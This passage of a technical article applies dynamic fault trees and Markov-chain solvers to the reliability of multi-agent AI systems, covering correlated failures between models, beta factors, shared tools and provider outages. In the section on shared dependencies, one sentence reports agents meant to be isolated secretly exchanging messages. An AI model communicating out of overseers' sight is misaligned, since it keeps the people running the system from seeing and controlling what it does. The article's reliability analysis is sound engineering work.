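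Discarding removes the distinction between those last two. The switch was still working when the main service went down, so the priority-AND gate can never fail, and Storm marks it fail-safe. Because the switch feeds no other gate, it becomes "don't care", and the solver ignores it from then on.

Symmetry reduction treats the workers as interchangeable, which requires them to have the same failure rates and the same connections to the rest of the tree. If worker 3 makes the first mistake, the solver acts as if worker 1 had made it. The saving grows quickly with the number of copies. Five identical subtrees with four states each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combined states, but only 56 if the solver just counts how many subtrees are in each state. Whether real agents are similar enough for this would have to be measured.

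Finally, the solver can merge states that have the same future. For example, the main service may be running without a usable fallback because the fallback is down, the switch is broken, or both. In all three cases, nothing can take over the next time the main service goes down, so the solver needs only one state. According to Hensel and colleagues, most algorithms for merging states need the complete chain first. With those algorithms, merging makes the chain quicker to solve but doesn't help if the chain is too large to build.

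Volk and colleagues timed three of these reductions separately on four benchmark trees. The table shows how many seconds it took to compute the probability of failure by a fixed time.

| Benchmark tree | No reduction | Symmetry only | Discarding only | Modules only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example computer system | 30.3 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiprocessor | 337.8 | 46.0 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
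| Railway crossing | 53.6 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensor filter | 22.1 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Modules alone cut the time for every tree to 0.2 seconds or less. The gains from symmetry and discarding depend on the tree. Symmetry made the railway crossing more than 500 times faster to solve but only halved the time for the example computer system, and discarding saved almost no time on the crossing.

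### Simultaneous failures and the compositional method

When one trigger makes several components fail at the same moment, the solver still has to process the failures in some order. An outage in the team's original tree disables three workers, which gives six possible orders, all with the same result. Storm checks in advance which triggered failures it can process in any order and then follows only one order for those.

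Sometimes the order does affect the result. Suppose two computers behind one network switch share a spare computer elsewhere, and the switch fails. The tree doesn't specify which of the two gets the spare. Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga (2010) point out that some dynamic fault trees allow several interpretations, so a tree can't always be converted to a plain Markov chain. In such cases, Storm leaves the choice open and builds a model that contains both options.

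Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga's *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* describes another way to build the chain. Each part of the tree becomes a small Markov chain that exchanges signals with the others. Software can then join the small chains one at a time and shrink the result after each step, so it never has to build the unreduced chain. Elderhalli and colleagues note that the program DFTCalc implements this approach.

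Volk and colleagues compared DFTCalc with their own solver, Storm, on 164 trees that rewriting had already simplified, with a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory per tree. When computing the probability of failure by a fixed time, DFTCalc solved 145 trees in about 26 hours total, while Storm solved all 164 in about 29 seconds. Storm's intermediate chains were often ten times smaller, although DFTCalc used less memory on some trees. Both programs have probably changed since 2016, so the results are better evidence about the two methods at that time than about today's software.

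### Exploring part of the chain

If the chain is still too large, the solver can build only part of it and compute bounds on the failure probability. For the lower bound, it assumes that the system never fails after entering an unexplored state, and for the upper bound, that it fails there immediately. If the gap is too wide, the solver explores more states and recomputes the bounds. Hensel and colleagues describe this as a standard option in Storm. On published benchmarks, it has cut solving time by roughly another factor of ten.

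The method works best when failures are rare. Suppose ten independent components each fail with probability 0.01 during a run, and the solver follows only the 101 histories, out of 9,864,101, that have at most two failures. The chance of three or more failures is about 0.0001, so the bounds differ by at most that much. This is precise enough if the system's failure probability is about 0.01, but if it is one in a million, the solver has to include histories with more failures.

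Agents often fail far more than 1% of the time. If each component fails with probability 0.3, the chance of three or more failures is 0.62, and the same bounds could be almost useless. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point, the solver would have to follow all 792,101 histories with up to seven failures. It can still merge states, but stopping early saves much less work.

### Which quantities the reductions preserve

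A reduction that is exact for one quantity may be wrong for another. Volk and colleagues list which ones are safe:

| Quantity | Modules | Discarding | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure by a fixed time | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of ever failing | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean time to failure | no | yes | yes |
| Expected number of component failures before the system fails | no | no | yes |
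| Probability that a given component has failed when the system fails | no | no | partly |
| Probability that a given component's failure brings the system down | no | yes | partly |

A solver can't compute a system's mean time to failure from its modules' means alone, because the result also depends on how each module's failure times are distributed. Suppose a system fails once two independent parts have both failed, and each part lasts 100 hours on average. If both always last exactly 100 hours, so does the system. If they have exponential lifetimes, the system lasts 150 hours on average. For static trees, Basgöze and colleagues approximate the mean by computing the failure probability at many time points, a million by default in one of their two methods.

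Solving a tree takes much longer without modules. Of the 164 trees above, Storm solved 157 for mean time to failure in a total of nearly four hours, but it solved all 164 for the fixed-time probability in 29 seconds. Fortunately, the fixed-time probability is the one needed for an agent with a budget of 50 steps.

*Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2024), in the last row of the table, measures how critical each component is, which matters when deciding which one to improve. It solves the modules separately, and its experiments show that this can limit the number of states.

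### The 2022 evaluation of Storm-dft

Basgöze and colleagues ran the largest test of the full modular method, comparing three methods on 124 trees on a desktop computer, with five minutes and 30 GB of memory per run. The first method turned the whole tree into a Markov chain. The second, an older modular method, could separate only parts directly beneath the top event. The new method could separate dynamic modules anywhere in the tree and used a decision diagram for the rest.

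| Source of the trees | Trees | Basic events | Static gates | Dynamic gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORT, a public benchmark collection | 68 | 6–87 | 1–50 | 0–44 |
| Static trees with a dynamic part inserted | 40 | 32–1,574 | 26–1,628 | 3 |
| Railway station areas | 8 | 194–545 | 153–487 | 19–54 |
| Vehicle guidance | 8 | 54–99 | 31–59 | 6–20 |

The new method solved nearly all 124 trees within a second and was several orders of magnitude faster than solving one chain for the whole tree. It solved the 40 trees with an inserted dynamic part within 0.1 seconds each, while the older modular method took up to 100 seconds. On most trees it could also compute the failure probability at 1,000 points in time within a second, because it reuses the solved chains.

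These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. To make the 40 trees with up to 1,574 basic events, Basgöze and colleagues took ordinary static trees and replaced one basic event in each with the same small dynamic tree. The older method can't separate a module in that position, so it had to turn the entire tree into a Markov chain. They also adapted the eight railway trees to contain modules and removed irrelevant functional dependencies from the eight vehicle guidance trees. They therefore built or altered 56 of the 124 trees in ways that suit the newer method. At least one of the other 68 has no dynamic gates.

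The railway trees also had small modules. The largest tree has 545 basic events and 54 dynamic gates, and after the solver replaced each module with a single basic event, no railway tree had more than 54 basic events left. This suggests modules of about ten basic events with one dynamic gate each. In the FFORT and vehicle guidance sets, by contrast, at least one tree was reduced to a single basic event, which means the entire tree was one dynamic module and splitting it did not help. Basgöze and colleagues say large dynamic modules remain a limit and suggest approximating them.

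### Newer solvers and the sizes they handle

Much of the recent work has extended these methods to new problems or improved the static part. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a set of tools that adds cyberattacks to fault trees, converts the result into a dynamic fault tree and can pass it to Storm. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's 2024 method is for static trees. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) handles imprecise failure probabilities in static trees and leaves dynamic trees to future work.

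Repair and non-exponential lifetimes remain difficult for exact solvers. *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) examines a repairable power supply with a battery and two diesel generators. Its exact method groups histories into classes and tracks the time distributions within each. The running time increased sharply beyond an expansion depth of 12, so the study combined the method with simulation.

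Unknown failure rates are another limit. The solver by Volk and colleagues can leave some rates as symbols and find the values that keep the mean time to failure above a target. This would help with a figure that is hard to measure, such as S for the switch in the team's tree. The method worked for trees with up to 20 basic events and three unknown rates, but it doesn't support the probability of failure by a fixed time.

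When the rates are known, engineers have solved much larger models of real systems. In *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues worked with BMW on trees of up to 300 elements, which they describe as larger than any before. In *Evolving PSA Methodologies*, Akmali, Plana and Sher modelled the emergency cooling system of a small nuclear reactor with 154 basic events, 93 static gates and 39 dynamic gates. They used SAFEST, a newer tool that also combines decision diagrams with Markov chains.

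A tree with hundreds of basic events is therefore solvable if its dynamic parts are small, and the static remainder can have more than a thousand events. The size of the largest dynamic module, and how many of its events the solver can merge, matter far more than the total number of events. For example, a module with 15 interchangeable workers that can each fail once needs 16 states. If the workers differ, it needs up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the order of their failures also matters, it could need about 3.6 trillion, far more than would fit in the 30 GB that Basgöze and colleagues allowed.

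## Checking for independent modules when agents share a base model

A solver finds modules from the structure of the fault tree. If two agents have no events in common beneath them in the tree, the solver treats them as independent, even if the analyst forgot to include something they share. So the analyst has to check the agents themselves for anything outside one agent's subtree that changes its failure probability.

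The company could test two workers from the bug-fixing team on the same 1,000 past bugs. Suppose each worker gets 100 of them wrong. If the workers are independent, both fail on about 10 bugs. If both fail on 60, then worker 2 fails on 60% of the bugs that worker 1 got wrong and about 4% of the others. The workers are then not separate modules, and the tree needs an event that connects them.

### Two copies of one model

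Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran this test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. In their main experiment, one agent worked on a retail or financial task and handed its result to another. Ordinary programs, not language models, judged whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B). They ran 18,000 tasks, 6,000 for each pairing.

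| Second agent | Its failure rate | When the first agent failed | When the first agent succeeded | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 92.0% | 1.4% | 90.0% |
| Same vendor, different model | 50.8% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| Different vendor | 36.9% | 87.3% | 6.0% | 79.4% |

When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 2,177 (90%) of the 2,418 tasks where at least one failed. If their failures had been independent, the share would have been about 24%.

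Ministral 8B, the model from the same vendor, has a lower share in the last column than the model from another vendor because it is weaker and often fails alone, not because its failures depend less on the first agent's. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so independent agents have an odds ratio of 1. The odds ratios were about 780 for the same model, 130 for a different model from the same vendor and 110 for a model from another vendor. Using a different model therefore lowered the dependence substantially, but the difference between the two vendors was within the margin of error. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that a different vendor would lower the dependence further, and they report that this prediction failed. They tested only one model of each kind,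 which is too few to conclude that vendors never matter.

Some of the dependence in this experiment may come from the handoff. If the first agent passes on a wrong result, the second may fail because of it, and the analyst can draw that as an ordinary connection in the tree. But the handoff can't be the only cause, because failures also overlapped in a layout where three agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two of them always ran on Mistral Small 24B, and both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks where either did. This layout is also closer to the bug-fixing team, whose workers don't communicate.

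The agents in these experiments failed on almost 40% of tasks, far more than a company would accept. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, with Mistral Small 24B as the second. Grok 4.5 failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. That pair also used a handoff, so the result doesn't show how much the two models share. The study covers only retail and financial tasks, and the models it swapped differ in ability as well as origin.

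### Different models, same mistakes

Voting is most dangerous when agents make the same mistake. The bug-fixing team's tree is built on the assumption that any two wrong fixes agree, and evidence from multiple-choice tests suggests that even different models often give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions and 349 models on a second set of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. Choosing the three best models may therefore produce a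 team with highly correlated errors.

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

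Part of that result comes from including weak models in the vote. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. Correlated errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points from that level.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similar dependence in forecasting. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 somewhat exaggerates what the models have in common, because any two forecasters who give an event a 50% chance will make the same error whatever the outcome.

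The analyst can reduce the dependence by picking models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. They then scored how often 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, with 0 as the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

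The reviewer in the bug-fixing team may also need an arrow from the shared cause D, even if it runs on a different model from the workers. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happens because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

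### Dependence that disappears when the task is fixed

The failures of two copies of a model can be strongly dependent across many tasks even when they are independent on each task. Suppose a model fails 97% of the time on 38% of tasks and 2% of the time on the other tasks. Two copies that sample their answers independently would both fail on 89% of the tasks where either fails, close to what Bhardwaj and colleagues measured. But once the type of task is known, one copy's failure doesn't make the other's any more likely.

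*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) provides some evidence that separately drawn answers have no further hidden connection. Ali had small models answer the same benchmark questions 30 to 100 times and checked whether some questions tended to be right or wrong together in the same pass. He found no such pattern in any of the 12 experiments where each answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), but he did find one in all three experiments where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

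The test compares different questions within one pass, so it doesn't directly measure two agents on the same task. It can also miss small groups of related questions. When only nine questions were related, it detected the pattern in at most a quarter of simulations. Still, the result suggests that the company should give each worker its own seed. If the workers also use the same worked examples, the analyst should consider these a possible shared cause.

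### Solving a vote with a shared cause

Dependence between agents doesn't prevent an exact solution if the analyst can identify its cause and that cause is fixed before the run. The solver can then condition on the cause, as it does on D in the team's tree.

As calculated earlier, a two-out-of-three vote fails 2.8% of the time if the workers are independent and each fails 10% of the time. Now suppose half of each worker's failures come from one shared cause that makes all three fail. The calculation has four steps:

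1. The shared cause is present in 5% of runs, and the team always fails in those runs.
2. In the other 95% of runs, each worker fails with probability (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, which is about 0.0526. This keeps its overall failure rate at 10%.
3. Without the shared cause, at least two workers fail with probability 3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³, about 0.0080.
4. The overall probability is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0080, about 0.058.

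The team fails 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate calculated by assuming independence. This result is still exact, and the solver needed only one extra calculation. In the full tree for the bug-fixing team, using the earlier figures for the reviewer and the model service, the probability of accepting a wrong fix rises from 4.3% to 7.2%.

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that comes from the shared cause, and it is 0.5 in this example. The table shows how it changes the vote when each worker fails 10% of the time.

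| Beta factor | Probability that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Engineers commonly assume a beta factor of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for redundant hardware. Even values this small matter when components are reliable. If three components each fail 1% of the time, a beta factor of 0.1 raises the failure probability of a majority vote from 0.03% to 0.12%.

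The measurements above imply much higher beta factors for agents. Under the beta-factor model, two agents both succeed only if the shared cause is absent and neither fails for its own reasons. The probability that the shared cause is absent is therefore the product of the agents' separate success rates, divided by the rate at which both succeed. For the two copies of Mistral Small 24B in the handoff, this is 0.606 × 0.629/0.597, or about 0.64. The shared cause is then present in 36% of tasks and accounts for about 98% of the second agent's failures. The same calculation gives a beta factor of about 0.9 for the two copies that worked separately. At that value, adding two more workers and a vote cuts the failure rate only from 10% to 9%.

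These beta factors depend on the tasks as well as the models. Tasks that are all equally difficult for the model would give lower values. The company should therefore estimate its own beta factor on bugs like the ones it expects the team to fix.

### What conditioning assumes

Conditioning gives the right answer only if the agents are independent once the shared cause is fixed. The beta-factor model also assumes that the cause makes every agent fail, but a misleading bug report, for example, may only make failure more likely.

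Suppose D, the condition in which the base model tends to misjudge a bug, is present in 20% of tasks. Each worker fails on 42% of those tasks and 2% of the others, so its overall failure rate is again 10%. The vote fails 38% of the time when D is present and 0.1% when it is absent, which averages to 7.7%. That is higher than the 5.8% in the beta-factor example, even though any two given workers fail together in only 3.6% of tasks, compared with 5.3% there. The vote fails more often because D only makes each worker more likely to fail, so joint failures are spread over more tasks than when a common cause makes all three workers fail at once, and two failures are enough to make the vote fail. Knowing how often two agents fail together is therefore not enough to determine how often a vote among three will fail.

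To check the assumption, the company can sort its past bugs by type and repeat the two-worker test within each type. If the workers' failures are still related, it needs to use narrower types or add another shared cause to the model. It can also run the workers many times on a single bug, which removes every difference between tasks. Each extra yes-or-no cause can double the number of calculations, so ten causes could require 1,024.

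A shared cause that arises during the run has to go into the Markov chain as a transition that affects several workers at once. For example, if a shared file becomes corrupted at step 20, the workers are independent before that point and dependent afterwards. Exact methods exist for this case too. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) computes the average time to failure for systems in which shocks can disable several components at once. The method was tested on networks with up to 30 components, but it requires the components to have interchangeable failure behaviour.

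### A vote among three real agents

The vote on chemical hazard codes by Tunctürk and colleagues shows how hard it is to measure the shared cause with a small sample. The 270 calls covered only nine substances, and the analysis left out three calls that failed for technical reasons. On the seven substances with more than one hazard code, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made seven in 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70.

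They then estimated each model's failure probability across all substances, giving 80% of the weight to substances with several codes. The range was 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini, 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini and 33.9% to 37.7% for Qwen. The vote's calculated range of 3.6% to 6.2% was better than Gemini's and Qwen's but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini's.

Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the beta factor and the probability that the program counting the votes fails. The table shows some of the resulting ranges for the system's failure probability.

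| Beta factor | Vote counter fails 0.1% of the time | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6–6.2% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.6–6.6% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.6–7.2% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The beta factor seems to matter very little here because of how the study defines it. The shared cause accounts for a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model almost never fails. The vote is more likely to fail because both weaker models are wrong than because of the shared cause, and the table doesn't vary the dependence between those two models.

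The data are also weak evidence about that dependence. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, while Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three others. Only one vote failed, after a lost Gemini call left two models that had to agree and one of them omitted a code. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three, eight votes would have failed instead of one. With seven substances, the chance of no overlap was 4 in 7, so the two models' failures could easily have overlapped.

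So the repeated runs provide much less information than 270 separate tasks would. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once instead of every run, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the vote's range to 4.8–40.7%. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether the vote is better or worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If the company knows only how often each worker fails, it can still bound the vote's failure probability. Suppose three workers each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures never coincide, the vote never fails. At worst, each pair of workers fails together on a different 5% of tasks, so the vote fails on 15%. The rate can't be higher, because a failed vote needs at least two worker failures and there are only 30 worker failures per 100 tasks. The vote's failure probability is therefore between 0% and 15%, so the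 vote could fail more often than a single worker.

The bounds can be equally uninformative when every agent has to succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same task, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. If they all failed on the same quarter, the whole chain would succeed 75% of the time. If their failures were independent, it would succeed about 32% of the time.

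In such a chain, assuming independence usually underestimates the system's reliability, because agents that tend to fail together all succeed on more tasks. In the handoff between two copies of Mistral Small 24B, both succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected under independence. The assumption is dangerous mainly under AND and voting gates, where the system relies on agents not failing together.

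Measuring how often pairs of workers fail together helps, but it can still leave a wide range of possible failure rates for the vote. In the beta-factor example, each worker fails on 10% of tasks and each pair fails together on 5.3%. Given only those figures, the vote could fail on anywhere from 5.3% to 14.7% of tasks. The beta-factor model gives 5.8%, near the bottom of that range.

Collecting more data on pairs doesn't solve this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose separate and pairwise success rates matched a standard dependence model, but whose probability of all succeeding was 33%, not the 39% the model implied. They fitted the model to the simulated data and calculated lower bounds that should have been correct 95% of the time. The bounds were correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000 tasks, because the extra data made the estimate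 more precise around the wrong value.

Their alternative is a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity under a set of constraints. It assigns a probability to every combination of successes and failures, keeps those probabilities consistent with the measured success rates, allowing for sampling error, and finds the lowest possible probability that all agents succeed. It doesn't assume any particular form of dependence between agents. An analyst could use the same approach to find the highest probability that a vote fails, by maximizing the total probability of the combinations in which it fails.

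Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the program to four agents that worked on the same 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using only the success rates of individual agents and pairs, the program gave a lower bound of 0.2455 on the success probability, with 95% confidence. Adding the success rates of each group of three raised the bound to 0.4116.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of tasks. If the measured rates for individual agents and pairs had been exact, the program would have placed the probability between 0.508 and 0.557. Counting the tasks on which all four agents succeeded gives a better lower bound, about 0.50. The program is therefore most useful when the company has tested agents in pairs or groups of three but has not run the whole team.

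The program also becomes too large for long chains, because each added agent doubles the number of combinations. Four agents have 16, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest splitting a large system into groups and combining their bounds, but they have not measured how much precision this would lose.

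## Checking how many tools and services are shared

Besides sharing a base model, agents may call the same tools, log in with the same credentials and write to the same files. The company has to infer a shared weakness in the base model from test results, but it can find most of the other shared dependencies by listing what each agent uses. Some of these add one calculation to the solution, and others require combining whole modules.

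### Taking the inventory

The analyst can build the list in four steps:

1. List everything outside an agent's context that any step calls, reads or writes: tools, model services, credentials, file stores and memory stores. Run logs are a better source than design documents.
2. Draw a grid with the steps as rows and the items as columns, and mark each use as a call, a read or a write.
3. Write down what each item depends on in turn, such as a login system, a usage quota or a cloud data centre, and add those as columns.
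4. Group the steps by module and count the items that more than one module uses.

The list for the bug-fixing team might look like this:

| Item | Used by | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | workers, reviewer | fixed before the run |
| Access token for the code repository | workers, reviewer | usually fixed before the run |
| Model service and fallback | workers, reviewer | can go down during the run |
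| Test server | workers, reviewer | can go down during the run |
| Usage quota with the model provider | workers, reviewer | every call uses some of it |
| Build cache (compiled files kept for reuse) | workers | workers read it and write to it |

Only the model service is already in the team's tree. The build cache is easy to miss because the workers never message each other, but one worker's bad file can still end up in another's build through the cache.

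The third step matters because tools that look separate can fail together. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that mail, calendar and search tools in Claude's Microsoft 365 connector returned errors for many requests for just over 24 hours in November. All three failed because of one fault at Microsoft, so a tree with an independent basic event for each tool would have been wrong. A tool can also fail because of a company that its provider relies on. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, the coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several providers, blamed one of its outages on simultaneous problems at Grok and Claude.

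Even a careful list can miss dependencies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages, which no diagram of the system would have shown. The company can test its grid by breaking one item at a time in a test environment and recording which steps go wrong.

### Why a shared tool merges modules

The solver can reduce each module to one probability only if the modules are independent. If two modules use the same test server, and a functional dependency runs from the server to a step in each, a server crash disables both steps at once. Two separate probabilities don't account for that, so the solver has to treat both modules and the server as one larger module.

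Merging two modules can greatly increase the number of states. If one has 500 states and the other 200, the solver handles 700 states when they are separate. The merged module can have 500 × 200 = 100,000 states, or 200,000 once the solver also records whether the server is up.

Shared failures avoid the problem in two cases. If the failure brings down the whole system by itself, the analyst can connect it directly to the top OR gate, as with the model outage in the team's tree. If the modules contain only static gates, the analyst can replace each functional dependency with an OR gate, so that a step fails if it goes wrong by itself or if the server fails. The decision diagram then tests the server's state once, and no merged Markov chain is needed.

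In other cases, the analyst can try to separate the modules again by conditioning on the shared item's state. Whether this works depends on when and how that state is determined.

### Conditions fixed before the run

An access token either has or hasn't expired when the run starts, so the analyst can condition on it the same way as on D, with one extra solve.

Agents often can't fix such a problem themselves. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggested next steps required a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. An agent that can only call tools can't do any of these, so an expired token would usually last for the whole run. When the message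 named the server's login tool, agents recovered from expired credentials 84% of the time. With messages like that, an expired token is better modeled as a shared cause that raises each agent's failure probability than as a functional dependency.

Many other tool faults also persist. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from the public code of 1,774 tool servers. Of the failures with a clear duration, 91.3% were permanent, recurring on every call until someone fixes them. Another 8.0% came and went in bursts, and 0.75% happened once. People are more likely to report faults they can reproduce, so the permanent share is probably lower in everyday use. The figures also don't measure how often tools fail.

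Iannillo and colleagues then injected this mix of faults into 450 agent runs. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and the agent software. A broken tool therefore led to a poor answer much more often than to no answer. For the bug-fixing team, this supports drawing a test-server fault as a cause of wrong fixes. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, in some cases because the agent never called a tool, so a gate that makes every dependent fail would overstate the effect. The tests used only 25 tasks and two models from one family.

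Agents' own mistakes with tools don't belong in the inventory. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, tool-related errors made up between 28% and 47% of the diagnosed failures of ten models from Anthropic and Google. These were mistakes such as malformed calls, choosing the wrong tool or not using a tool, so the figures are not outage rates.

The surrounding software can also contain shared mistakes before a run starts. The system in *When Errors Become Narratives* ran about 40 scheduled jobs. An automated tool edited eight of the job scripts and made the same programming error in each. A safeguard caught the error and let the jobs continue, so all eight skipped a new validation step. A fault tree that treated the eight missed checks as independent would have given this outcome a probability close to zero.

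### Content filters

A model provider's content filter blocks requests that it classifies as unsafe. The three workers all read the same bug report, so a description of a security hole that triggers the filter could stop all of them. The report's text is fixed before the run, so the analyst can condition on it. If the triggering text instead comes from a web page that an agent opens at step 30, the block is an event during the run.

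The filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found in Who&When show how much this can matter. They occurred in 45% of the hand-built team's failed runs, but in none of the 126 other failed runs in the collection. The figure comes from a text search of the raw logs, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But it is a share of failed runs, and the probability of a crash per run could be much lower.

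The lead agent directed all the others, so one blocked request was enough to end the run. But in 21 of the 25 crashed runs where the program supplied the final answer, the human labelers blamed an agent other than the lead. An analyst who estimated basic events from their labels would make the web-browsing agent look unreliable and leave the filter out of the tree.

### Outages that begin during a run

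Providers publish uptime figures that help estimate how often a model service is down. Anthropic reported 99.17% uptime for its API, the interface programs use to call the model, over the 90 days to 10 June 2026. Its figure on 26 August was 99.46%. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs in early September. The services were therefore down 0.06% to 0.83% of the time.

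These percentages can understate the problem. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that operators such as OpenAI give a partial outage, which affects only some users, 30% of the weight of a major one. Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of partial outages in the 14 months to August 2024, which would count as 502 minutes under that weighting.

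The same data help separate outages that begin before a run from those that begin during it. Outages lasted 67 minutes on average for Anthropic's API and 76 for OpenAI's. Suppose a service is down 0.5% of the time, in outages of 70 minutes, and a run takes 25 minutes. The probability that the service is already down when the run starts is 0.5%. The probability that an outage begins during the run is about 0.5% × 25/70, or 0.2%. A program that checks the service before starting would therefore avoid nearly three-quarters of these outages. The earlier illustrative rate of 0.001 per step for M amounts to about 5% per run, which seems more than 20 times too high given the 0.2% estimate.

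The analyst has two exact methods for an outage that begins during the run. Suppose the test server crashes with probability 0.001 per step and stays down. Each worker makes an uncorrected mistake with probability 0.002 per step while the server works and 0.01 after it crashes.

One method keeps the server in the Markov chain, which then needs only five states. Four of them combine whether the server is up or down with whether zero or one worker is wrong, and the fifth covers a lost vote.

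The other method averages over the starting time. There are 51 cases, one for a crash at each of the 50 steps and one for no crash. In each case the workers are independent, so the solver can calculate their failure probabilities separately and apply the voting formula. If the crash affects steps k to 50, for example, each worker fails with probability

1 − 0.998^(k−1) × 0.99^(51−k).

Both methods give a 3.3% probability that the vote fails, compared with 2.5% if the server never crashed. The analyst can also get an upper bound of 4.1% with only two solves by treating every crash as if it had happened before step 1.

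The better method depends on the size of the modules and the number of shared services. For the modules with 500 and 200 states, keeping the server as a state could require 200,000 states, but averaging over the outage's starting time needs only 51 solves of each module. With three shared services, however, there are 51³ = 132,651 combinations of starting times, while keeping the services as states makes the chain only eight times larger. If an outage ends during the run, averaging must also cover its ending time, so keeping it as a state is usually simpler. Chu and colleagues found that 37% of Anthropic's incidents and 20% of OpenAI's were over within half an hour, so this case is not rare.

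### When the fallback goes down too

The team's tree treats outages of the main service and the fallback as independent. If each is down 0.5% of the time, both are down 0.0025% of the time. If one in ten of the main service's outages also affects the fallback, both are down 0.05% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

A fallback from the same provider offers little protection. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. According to Notebookcheck, a single incident on 3 September 2026 affected at least five Claude model versions, so switching between them would not have helped.

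The evidence on different providers is less clear. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers and suggested using one as a backup for another. In their data, however, ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of days overall, but on seven of the 29 days (24%) when Claude had one. Seven days are too few to prove a connection, and both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which would cause some overlap even if they shared no equipment. That overlap still makes the backup less useful to a company that runs its agents during office hours.

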